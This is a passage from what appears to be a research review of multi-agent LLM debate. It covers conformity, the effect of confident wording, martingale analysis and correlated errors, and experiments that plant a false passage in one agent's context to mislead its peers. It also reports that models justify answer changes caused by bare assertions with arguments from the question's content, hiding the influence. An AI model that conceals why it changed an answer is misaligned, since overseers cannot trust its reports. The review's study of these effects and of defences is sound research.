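The label on a message can change its effect even when the text stays the same. Batra and colleagues swapped an agent's previous response with a disagreeing peer's, so that the peer's text appeared as the agent's own. The margin between the two responses shifted towards the one labelled as the agent's own, by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma. Moving the labelled text elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by at most about 0.03.

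Ni found no such advantage for a model's own text. Qwen3.5-27B's earlier solution protected right answers from a wrong note about as well whether the prompt presented it as the model's own work or another participant's. However, besides using a different model, Batra and colleagues made the reader choose between two full responses, where a label might decide the choice, while Ni set a full solution against a short note, with or without an argument. Ni's data also do not rule out an ownership effect of about five percentage points.

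Descriptions of the peer matter too. Batra and colleagues described the peer either as a tenured professor in the field or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the margin towards the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person → professor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
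| Poor → strong track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| No description → professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

In all three models, a peer's track record mattered more than its title, and a peer described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. This fits Weng and colleagues' results for Llama3-70B and GPT-4o when their peers had been right in earlier rounds.

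Status had a larger effect in Ni's experiment. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered reliably, attributing a wrong note to a professor of the subject instead of another participant added roughly 10 percentage points to the error rate, or about 25 if the note included a false argument. Attributing it to the session's organiser had nearly the same effect, although the prompt didn't say the organiser had any expertise. However, a quiz organiser might have the answers, so the model may not have deferred to rank alone.

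### Evidence or group pressure

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform: informational influence, in which a person takes others' answers as evidence about what is true, and normative influence, in which a person goes along with others to be accepted or avoid conflict. When applied to language models, these terms describe only which features of a prompt change the answer.

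In Hu and Qu's test, removing the group did not remove most of the effect, as would be expected if models yielded mainly to the group. They conclude that most of the effect is informational. The influence of track records also supports this conclusion, because a peer's record is better evidence than its title of whether it is likely to be right.

But models don't weigh evidence very sensibly. In another test with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and Qu used a single clause to attribute the repeated wrong answer to different sources. The models lost 98.9 per cent of their right answers when the clause cited a retrieved reference, 91.5 per cent when it cited a person, and 52.0 per cent even when it called the text an unrelated random string, which is no evidence. The source description mattered, but some of the effect seems to come from just having the wrong answer in the prompt, which is neither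 informational nor normative influence.

Group membership can also change answers without providing evidence, as Soffer and colleagues' test with meaningless colour groups showed.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision with no right answer to isolate normative influence. A model joins a meeting that is voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gives the model a private preference for one fruit and states that other participants, four in the main comparison, prefer the other. In one version the ballot is secret, and in another everyone will see how each participant voted. The peers' opinions are the same in both versions, so evidence about the fruit can't explain a difference in how the model votes.

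Four of the six models changed their vote more often when the ballot was public: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the public ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would count in its performance review. Gemini 2.5 and all three GPT models also conformed more when they would keep working with the same people. Five of the six models followed the other participants more often when the prompt said those participants had seen the room's wall colour and lighting.

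None of these changes affected Llama-3.1-8B. But it lost 68.6 per cent of its right answers when shown Hu and Qu's bare lines, so a model unaffected by its peers in one setting can still be easy to mislead in another.

The vote shows that a social setting can change a model's choice when nothing factual is at stake. Bito and colleagues did not test how often such a setting would make a model abandon a right answer. The mention of a public ballot or a performance review might also prompt a model to play a person who wants to fit in. Either way, prompts that give agents names, managers and reviews may add pressure to conform that is absent when agents only exchange answers.

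On factual questions, the evidence favours the informational explanation for most of the effect, if "informational" includes a crude tendency to follow whatever answer is in the prompt. Hiding the agents' identities would therefore not protect a group from a wrong answer that agents adopt even when it isn't attributed to anyone.

### Whether confident errors spread best

A confident error seems likely to spread further than a hesitant one, and *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) appears to support this. In its experiment, one copy of a model defended a common falsehood in forceful, emotional language with no hint of doubt, another explained the right answer neutrally, and a third judged between them. The study tested five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the judges sometimes chose the falsehood, and did so with high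 confidence.

The design can't isolate the effect of confidence, though, because the forceful advocate always defended the falsehood and the calm one always defended the truth. A judge that already believed the falsehood would have chosen it regardless of tone.

Hu and Qu's results seem to count against the claim. Their loosely worded, named peers reversed 66.8 per cent of right answers, about as many as the bare lines did. The bare lines have no speaker, so named people who flatly state the answer are a fairer comparison. They reversed only 55.1 per cent, so loose wording went with more reversals. But the introduction to the loosely worded lines also said that the people had discussed the question, which could have made their agreement more convincing, and "I'm fairly sure" is a very mild hedge.

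Ni tests this more directly by changing only the sentence that gives the answer. The confident version was "The answer is B", and the hedged one said that the answer was probably B but that the writer was not sure. Confident wording made Qwen3.5-27B easier to mislead, adding about 16 percentage points to its error rate across the different authors and positions, and about 27 if a false argument followed. Without the note, the model almost never missed these questions.

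Smaller models may respond differently. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a peer's estimate of how likely a claim was to be true, worded neutrally, assertively, with hedges or at length. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses as rules for simulated populations of 10,000 agents. Assertive messages led to a lower final average belief than hedged ones under Qwen2.5-3B's rules (0.30 versus 0.61), but a higher one under Qwen2.5-1.5B's (0.95 versus 0.87). These averages combine true and false claims, so they don't show which wording spreads errors best, but they suggest that the effect of confident wording varies between models.

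The claim is therefore well supported for one mid-sized model and unsettled for other models. A peer that expresses doubt can also affect a model without giving it a new answer. In an experiment by Qu and colleagues, a model's confidence fell most when none of its six peers committed to an answer.

If confident wording does help an error spread, an agent's confidence after adopting an error matters. In Hu and Qu's main test, models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the new answer an average probability of 0.92. Before the models read the lines, the wrong option named in them had a probability of only 0.06. These are probabilities of an option letter, and a model may still write cautiously, but the 0.92 shows little sign that the model had disagreed earlier.

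The models' explanations also hide the influence of bare assertions. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify changes that such assertions had caused, the models argued from the content of the question in 95 per cent of their explanations and acknowledged having reconsidered in only 1.4 per cent. Hu and Qu did not pass these explanations on to other models, but in a debate the next agent would read such an explanation as a new argument for the wrong answer, with no sign that it began as a bare assertion.

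## What one misinformed agent does to a debate

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the peers' messages, so the peers' answers never changed. In a real debate, the agent with the wrong answer also reads its peers' solutions and may correct its answer before it misleads them. Whether the group gains or loses depends on how often the agent is corrected and how often it misleads its peers.

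### Errors the models make themselves

Wynn and colleagues ran debates on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, covering every mixture of the models, and ran each group five times on 100 questions per task. Debate lowered accuracy compared with a vote on the agents' independent answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task. It lowered accuracy for all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points, but raised it for six of the ten on GSM8K. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, so the consistent drop on CommonSenseQA is better evidence than any single figure.

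Mistral-7B was less accurate on its own than Llama or GPT-4o-mini. Debate among three Llama agents lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points on CommonSenseQA, 3.8 on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K. Replacing one of them with a Mistral agent roughly doubled the losses, to 8.0, 8.2 and 6.8 points. But two GPT-4o-mini agents debating with a Mistral agent lost at most 2.2 points.

Overall, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and these harmful changes were more common in the second round than in the first. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of its peers shared it, and the risk fell as more peers agreed. This fits the results with scripted peers, but it doesn't prove that the lack of agreement caused the change. If only one of three agents gets a question right, the question is probably hard, and models change their answers more often on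 hard questions anyway.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found a similar loss on a simpler task. Their agents, small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, read a question, the reference answer and a student's solution, and decide whether the solution is correct. Three agents first decide separately. They then criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds, stopping once all three agree. If they never agree, the majority decides. In all seven main configurations, the debate was 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member working alone.

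The most accurate of these debates, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.0 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for the model alone. When the copies began with different verdicts, wrong reasoning from peers swayed the correct agent in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. The total loss was still small, partly because a debate ended at once if all three copies began with the same verdict. However, Laddha and colleagues compared the debate with a single agent rather than with a vote among three independent agents. One of the three copies also ran with more randomness than the single agent, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat even without discussion.

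### Planting a false passage

The errors in these debates arose on their own, so the number of wrong agents varied from question to question. Becker and colleagues controlled that number by giving a false passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents in a debate. A misinformed agent is one that received the passage, so it follows the protocol but has a false claim in its context. The agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, which are larger than the models in the other two studies but are not frontier models.

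The debates covered three tasks. In WinoGrande, the agents fill a gap in a sentence with one of two options. In part of the ETHICS dataset, they decide whether most people would call an action ethical or unethical. In Complex Web Questions, they answer multi-step factual questions without being given options. One question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but according to the false passage, the country with code 856 has a long-standing cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which often confuses tourists about dialling codes. Since 856 is the code for Laos, the passage points to a wrong answer without naming it.

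When an agent worked alone with such a passage, its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant or empty text changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that an irrelevant false passage lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on the ethics task by 19 points. Rewriting the false fact as a rumour, a hoax, propaganda or satire made little difference, so the debates used the plain version.

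Becker and colleagues used only the passages that GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash both judged to support a wrong answer and contradict the right one. For WinoGrande, whose sentences describe invented scenes, the passage only had to support the wrong answer. Of about 380 questions in each set, this left 98 factual questions, 114 on ethics and 183 from WinoGrande.

The passages selected for the debates were much more misleading than the others in the collection. On the ethics task, they lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points, while the rest lowered it by 14 to 27. The debate results therefore apply to strongly misleading text, and an average passage from the collection would do less damage. But Llama-3.3-70B wrote all of the debate passages, and when Becker and colleagues had the other two models write false passages, those misled all three models more, so a stronger source of false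 text could do more harm than an average passage from this collection.

### Debate against an equal vote

The table shows each debate's accuracy minus the accuracy of the matching vote without communication, in percentage points. In the matching vote, the same number of samples had the passage. These debates also ended in a vote.

| Task and model | None misinformed | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
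| Factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B | −2 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Factual questions, GLM-4.7-Flash | +2 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| Factual questions, GPT-OSS-120B | +2 | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| Ethics, Llama-3.3-70B | +1 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Ethics, GLM-4.7-Flash | −1 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| Ethics, GPT-OSS-120B | +2 | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| WinoGrande, Llama-3.3-70B | −2 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| WinoGrande, GLM-4.7-Flash | +3 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
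| WinoGrande, GPT-OSS-120B | +4 | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With no misinformed agent, debate was about as accurate as the vote but used roughly ten times as many tokens. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better, and on the ethics task it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. Of these losses, only those for GPT-OSS-120B on ethics and Llama-3.3-70B on WinoGrande remained significant after a correction for making 72 comparisons. When the last speaker decided the debate's answer instead of a vote, the losses on ethics grew to between 15 and 20 points, and all three remained significant.

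A debate can look more robust than it is when its accuracy is judged without a comparison. With one misinformed agent among three, GPT-OSS-120B's debates on ethics still reached the right answer on 73.1 per cent of the questions, which could pass for robust. With no misinformed agent, the figure was 88.6 per cent. Voting without communication fell only from 86.8 to 84.8 per cent, because the other two agents nearly always outvoted the misinformed one.

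With two or three misinformed agents, debate was usually more accurate than the vote, but the group did not recover fully. The largest gain was for GLM-4.7-Flash on ethics with all three agents misinformed, where debate raised accuracy from 20.2 to 44.2 per cent. Without the false passage, the same debate reached 87.7 per cent. For every model and task, a debate among three misinformed agents was at least 16 points less accurate than a single agent without the passage.

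### Why the effect of debate reverses

Majority voting can explain much of this reversal. Suppose two of the three agents are right. Correcting the third leaves the group right, but misleading either of the other two makes the group wrong. If only one agent is right, misleading it leaves the group wrong, but correcting either of the others makes the group right. The same amount of influence between agents can therefore hurt a group that starts with a right majority and help one that starts with a wrong majority.

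The results on ethics and WinoGrande, where each question has only two possible answers, fit this explanation closely. Across all 18 combinations of model, task and number of misinformed agents (at least one), debate lowered accuracy whenever the vote was right on more than half of the questions and raised it whenever the vote was right on less than half.

The explanation also covers the one row of the table where debate never helps. The false passages misled Llama-3.3-70B less on WinoGrande than they did the other models. Its vote was still right on 66 per cent of the questions with two misinformed agents and on 59 per cent with three, and debate lowered its accuracy by 7 points each time.

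The gains with a misinformed majority are weak evidence that the agents reached the truth through argument, because when there are only two answers, even random changes of answer would help a group that is usually wrong. Becker and colleagues got better evidence by giving agents a true, relevant passage instead of a false one. On WinoGrande, one agent with a true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the improvement that three such agents produced, whereas one misinformed agent caused only 25 to 28 per cent of the damage that three caused. True information therefore seems to have spread better than false information on this task. The difference was smaller on the factual questions, where GLM-4.7-Flash showed none.

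The debate and the vote are not fully comparable because the agents received the passage differently. In the vote, it came at the end of the prompt as information the agent had. In the debate, it was part of the agent's role description, and the discussion came after it. Ni's experiments showed that the position of a false claim can change its effect considerably. If the role description made the passage less convincing, some of the gain with two or three misinformed agents came from the prompt rather than the discussion. The comparison would then also underestimate the harm from one misinformed agent.

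### Frequent disagreement

Becker and colleagues tested whether having a document to cite helps a misinformed agent persuade its peers. In debates with one misinformed agent, they took the uninformed agents that disagreed with it in the first turn and counted how many held its answer in the second. They did the same for uninformed agents that disagreed with the other uninformed agent. The table gives the range across the three models, in per cent.

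| Task | Adopted the misinformed agent's answer | Adopted the other uninformed agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 10–32 | 26–39 |
| Ethics | 20–25 | 48–50 |
| WinoGrande | 18–28 | 44–71 |

The misinformed agent was less persuasive in every case, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. When two uninformed agents disagree, the answer that spreads is usually right, which may make it easier to accept. Between the second and third turns, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. Still, these figures give no evidence that the false passage made an agent more persuasive.

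Yet the misinformed agent changed more answers in total, because it disagreed much more often. It disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93 per cent of cases, while an uninformed agent did so in 7 to 39 per cent. For example, if a misinformed agent disagrees with a peer in 60 of 100 debates and persuades it a quarter of the time, it changes 15 answers. An uninformed agent that disagrees in 10 debates and persuades the peer half the time changes 5. The actual debates averaged 0.17 to 0.53 changes per debate towards the misinformed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed agent's.

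Influence ran in both directions, and the agents became more alike. On the ethics task, the share of uninformed agents with the wrong answer rose from 16 per cent in the first turn to between 26 and 31 per cent in the third, depending on the model. Over the same period, the share of misinformed agents with the wrong answer fell from between 53 and 64 per cent to between 31 and 47 per cent. When two uninformed agents can outvote a misinformed one, the group gains little from the misinformed agent's improvement and loses more from the other two getting worse.

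Larger majorities were not much better at correcting misinformed agents. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, only 10 to 36 per cent of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate rose from 15 per cent with two uninformed peers to 36 per cent with four, but the other two models showed no such clear increase.

Group accuracy also fell as the number of misinformed agents grew, rather than dropping all at once when they became a majority. With GPT-OSS-120B and a final vote, accuracy was 78.7 per cent with no misinformed agents, 77.6 with one, 66.7 with two, 65.0 with three, 54.6 with four and 51.4 with five. These figures come from a single run on 183 questions, so differences of a few points between neighbouring steps mean little.

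### Speaking last

How often peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer depended heavily on when it spoke. Peers that disagreed with it then adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, 8 to 33 per cent when it spoke second and 0 to 17 per cent when it spoke first.

Part of this difference may arise because the measure counts only peers that still disagree at the end of a turn. If the misinformed agent speaks first, the others see its solution before they answer. Any peer it persuades immediately drops out of the count, and those that remain have already rejected its answer. If it speaks last, its peers have not yet seen its answer when they give theirs in the first turn, so easily persuaded peers are still in the count. The prompt may add to the effect because it tells each agent to improve the current solution, and the next turn may begin with the last speaker's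 version.

A fixed speaking order can make misinformation look unusually persuasive. In an earlier set of debates, Becker and colleagues always had the misinformed agent speak last. On the factual questions, peers using Llama-3.3-70B adopted its answer 60 percentage points more often than an uninformed agent's, and those using GPT-OSS-120B did so 45 points more often. This advantage disappeared when the researchers randomized the misinformed agent's position for each question. They did not test debates where the order changes between turns.

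Speaking order matters even more under the last-speaker decision, where a misinformed agent who speaks last decides the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than this rule on ethics for all three models and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS-120B. With three misinformed agents, the last-speaker decision ranged from about as accurate as voting to 9 points more accurate. The better rule therefore depends on how many agents are misinformed, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance.

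### A warning and a verifier

To get agents to give up fewer right answers, Wynn and colleagues told them that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The number of right answers they gave up didn't fall significantly, and in many cases it rose. The instruction gave agents a reason to be right but didn't help them work out which answers were wrong.

Becker and colleagues had more success with a sentence warning every agent that any extra information given to participants might be unreliable, and telling them to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the exception being Llama-3.3-70B on the factual questions. Accuracy rose by as much as 18 percentage points when the agents voted and 28 when the last speaker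 decided.

The warning helped less often when only one agent was misinformed. It raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS-120B, on ethics. In the other cases, the majority, which had not been misinformed, was already deciding most questions correctly.

Such a warning could also make agents distrust true information, much as Hussain and Nielbo's prompt to reflect made models reject more corrections. Becker and colleagues therefore tested the warning with true passages and with no passage at all. With a final vote, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But the test had so few questions that it could have missed a loss of a few points. The warning also refers only to information supplied to the agents, so these results don't show whether it would help against errors a model makes by itself, as in Wynn and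 colleagues' debates.

The second remedy was a verifier, an extra agent that read the whole discussion and listed every factual claim the task did not support, noting whether each seemed plausible or doubtful. The debating agents received this list before giving their final answers and voting. In debates with one misinformed agent, the verifier changed 2 to 25 per cent of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On ethics, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama-3.3-70B and by 8 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

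Becker and colleagues point out that the agents received the list only after stating their solutions, and conclude that a remedy has to be part of the discussion itself. The verifier's instructions may also have contributed to the problem. Right answers to these tasks often depend on background knowledge that isn't in the question, so the list could cast doubt on good reasons as well as on the false passage.

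## Why debating agents come to make the same mistakes

A group can outvote a misinformed agent only if most of the other agents don't share its error. But agents that read each other's answers tend to get the same questions wrong.

### What a vote needs

Suppose three agents each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, so one agent being wrong does not change the probability that the others are wrong. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. If the agents were equally accurate but always gave the same answer, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time. All three would then be wrong on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 6.4 per cent when their errors are independent.

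When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote with less than half the votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that the accuracy of a vote approaches 100 per cent as the number of independent voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any other. With four options and a right answer that each voter is 20 percentage points more likely to choose than any other, the paper's general guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100 voters. If voters are most likely to choose a particular wrong answer, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it too. This is one way that copies of a model can share errors without communicating.

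### A debate reduced to counting

Choi and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of debate. Each agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. To answer, an agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that add up to one and whose averages match each answer's share of the total count. It then samples an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over many draws, an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6.

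After each round, the agent reads its peers' answers and adds one to the count for each answer it sees. If $\alpha_{i,t}$ is agent *i*'s list of counts after round *t*, and $c_{i,t}$ is the number of times it has just seen each answer, then

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Suppose the agent reads two peers that hold the same belief and so are each right with probability 0.6. There are three possible outcomes.

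| Peers' answers | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 5, 2 | 0.714 |
| One right | 0.48 | 4, 3 | 0.571 |
| Both wrong | 0.16 | 3, 4 | 0.429 |

On average, the two peers add 1.2 to the count for the right answer, so the expected count is 4.2 out of 7, which is still 0.6. In the full model, the agent also counts its own previous answer, and the expected count is 4.8 out of 8, again 0.6. A single debate can move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out over many debates.

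A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Let $p_{i,t}$ be agent *i*'s belief in the right answer after round *t*. The theorem by Choi and colleagues is that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}\,] = p_{i,t-1}$$

as long as the average belief of the agents whose answers it counts equals its own. This condition holds if all agents start with the same belief and everyone reads everyone. It can fail if, for example, three agents stand in a line and only the middle one reads both of the others, because their beliefs then drift apart.

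Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all the gain in accuracy from a debate comes from the majority vote. However, the theorem covers only how likely each agent is to be right, not how often the agents are right or wrong together. If three agents with counts of 3 and 2 all read the same three answers, they finish the round with identical counts, having all shifted towards the right answer in some debates and towards the wrong one in others. Across debates, each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time when it answers again. But the probability that all three are wrong has risen from 6.4 to 7.8 per cent, and the accuracy of their vote has fallen from 64.8 to 64.2 per cent. Reading the same messages is therefore enough to make shared errors more common, even if wrong answers are no more persuasive than right ones.

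### Seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, everyday scenes, common sense, and judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for debates in which every agent read all the others.

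| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

For Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99 per cent and the two-round debate 76 per cent. Across the other five benchmarks, the two-round debate averaged 1.3 points above the vote for Qwen but 1.4 points below it for Llama. The differences were small with larger models. Debates among Qwen2.5-32B agents scored within a point of the vote on both benchmarks tested, and debates among three GPT-4 agents scored within 1.6 points on all four.

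To test the martingale more directly, Choi and colleagues ran the next round of formal logic debates five times from the same point. Average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, close to the predicted zero. Over five rounds, the accuracy of the individual Qwen agents stayed nearly flat on most benchmarks, but fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent on formal logic and from 77.4 to 72.9 per cent on GSM8K.

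The flat lines may also leave out the most harmful part of the debate. A lone Qwen agent got 81.4 per cent of the arithmetic questions right, but the debating agents averaged only 54.0 per cent in the first round of the series. That round probably came after the agents had read each other's responses once. If so, accuracy on arithmetic fell mostly in that first exchange and then held steady.

Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may be due to how researchers extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method from an earlier debate study on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3 per cent and the vote 67.0. When they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, debate rose to 88.7 and the vote to 94.0. Batra and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data. Unreadable answers were most common before the debate and counted as wrong, which inflated debate's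 apparent gain to about three points.

### When debate is not neutral

The counting model gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Accuracy can fall if wrong messages persuade agents more often than right ones do, or if more agents are right than wrong, so that more can switch to a wrong answer than to a right one. It often fell in the debates studied by Wynn and colleagues.

In the model, debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged only if the agents also start with the same belief. Suppose one agent has counts of 4 right and 1 wrong, and the other has 2 right and 3 wrong, so they are right with probability 0.8 and 0.4. If each counts both answers, it adds an expected 1.2 right answers. The stronger agent then drops to 5.2 out of 7, or 0.74, and the weaker one rises to 3.2 out of 7, or 0.46. Their average stays at 0.6, but a designer who could have used the stronger agent alone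 is worse off.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. In debates that aimed for consensus, a pair performed close to the average of its two members. If one model was much stronger, it often abandoned a correct judgement to reach agreement.

An agent can also check whether a peer's solution is right, which the counting model leaves out. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this to the model as a "private critique", a further set of counts that comes from the agent's own examination of the debate. If training makes this critique favour the right answer, belief in that answer rises on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a similar 2025 theorem by another group, which shows that debate can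 beat a majority vote if one response is strongly consistent with the truth. This theorem doesn't contradict the martingale result, because it assumes that a good response has more influence than a bad one. Whether debate helps therefore depends largely on whether agents can recognise a correct solution.

### Three agents that count as one

Batra and colleagues had three agents debate for three rounds, then compared their final answers with the initial vote and with the answers of the control agents, which didn't see their peers. They call this control condition reflection. They compared only questions with a known, non-numeric answer on which every agent gave a readable response.

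Debate raised accuracy over the initial vote from 88.0 to 89.2 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B, from 77.3 to 77.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, and by 1.2 points in Gemma-4-E4B. Llama's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Wrong unanimity, where all the agents agree on a wrong answer, rose by more than accuracy did. It rose from 6.6 per cent after reflection to 9.8 per cent after debate in Qwen, from 11.8 to 19.2 per cent in Llama, and by 3.6 points in Gemma.

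Llama's results from debate were worse on knowledge questions than overall. Debate lowered accuracy on these questions from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent, and wrong unanimity was 22.9 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent after reflection. But on safety questions, debate raised accuracy from 73.9 to 78.1 per cent.

To express how closely the agents' errors are linked, Batra and colleagues calculate the number of effective independent voters. This is the number of independent voters that would carry the same error-correcting weight as the three agents. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the agents' correctness, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The average of three correlated votes has a variance (1 + 2*ρ*)/3 times that of a single vote, while the average of *n* independent votes has 1/*n* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

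$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

The three agents count as three voters when *ρ* = 0, as 1.5 when *ρ* = 0.5, and as one when *ρ* = 1.

Batra and colleagues ran longer debates, of twelve rounds, on 600 questions and applied this measure to the questions on which the agents initially disagreed. By the end, three debating agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model (*ρ* of about 0.90 to 0.97). Three agents that had instead reflected alone for twelve rounds counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters (*ρ* of about 0.21 to 0.38). The reflecting agents counted as fewer than three because the same questions are hard for every copy of a model.

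Most of the loss of independence came early. After three rounds, debating agents were already equivalent to 1.15 to 1.33 independent voters on the questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 1.80 to 2.34 under reflection.

A value close to one can also come from a good debate, since agents that shared everything they knew and then all gave the best available answer would count as a single voter. The debate helps if the agents' shared answer is better than the result of a vote held at the start, and here it was better by about a point at most.

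Debate also makes unanimity less useful as a sign that an answer is reliable. After twelve rounds of reflection, Qwen's agents still disagreed on 16.4 per cent of the 600 questions, and a designer could have sent those questions to a person or a stronger model. After twelve rounds of debate, they disagreed on only 0.7 per cent, and they agreed on a wrong answer for 13.7 per cent of the questions with a known answer, compared with 8.8 per cent after reflection.

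### How two against one becomes unanimous

To find out where these unanimous answers came from, Batra and colleagues followed questions on which the agents first split two to one. After three rounds, these groups were unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often under debate as under reflection. The table shows which answer they settled on, and how often any group that initially disagreed was unanimous after twelve rounds. All figures are percentages.

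| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous debates that settled on the initial majority's answer | 76 | 73 | 83 |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds of debate | 98.9 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds of reflection | 36.8 | 35.9 | 35.4 |

The initial majority usually prevailed, whether it was right or wrong. In Qwen, the final unanimous answer matched that of the initial majority in 76 per cent of the debates that ended correctly and 76 per cent of those that ended wrongly. In Llama, it matched in 64 per cent of the debates that ended correctly and 80 per cent of those that ended wrongly. So in most debates that began with a split and ended in a unanimous error, two agents started with the wrong answer and the third adopted it. Less often, a single wrong agent persuaded two that were right, as in the party problem.

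Voting would also have returned the wrong answer in most of these cases, which explains how agents can end up unanimously wrong much more often while accuracy hardly changes. Debate mainly removes dissent from the answer the vote would have given. When the initial majority was wrong, debates in Qwen and Llama ended with all three agents on that answer 76 per cent of the time. Under reflection, the figure was 54 per cent in Qwen and 43 per cent in Llama.

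More rounds of debate rarely changed the agents' answers. In the twelve-round debates, 90 per cent of Qwen groups, 70 per cent of Llama groups and 88 per cent of Gemma groups never changed an answer after the first turn. Under reflection, the figures were 80 per cent for Qwen, 14 per cent for Llama and 67 per cent for Gemma.

The counting model doesn't predict such strong agreement. In that model, agents that share a belief of 0.6 sample their answers separately, so they continue to disagree. Real agents seem to switch to an answer because the majority gave it, as they did in the experiments with scripted peers. The model explains why exchanging answers need not improve accuracy on average, but it underestimates how much the exchange increases agreement.

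### The case for debate

Debate can help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving little average gain. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate only slightly beat voting at a matched budget for this reason. Debate would be more useful if a system could predict which questions it would help with. The study tried to do this from three initial votes, but could identify only the questions on which debate was safe, not those on which it was useful.

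Agents do correct each other. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small language models debated for three rounds, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones in every setting, unlike in the debates studied by Wynn and colleagues. Compared with a single agent, debate raised accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonSenseQA. But it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples, the same number of responses as in the debate. The debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because agents reread the growing discussion.

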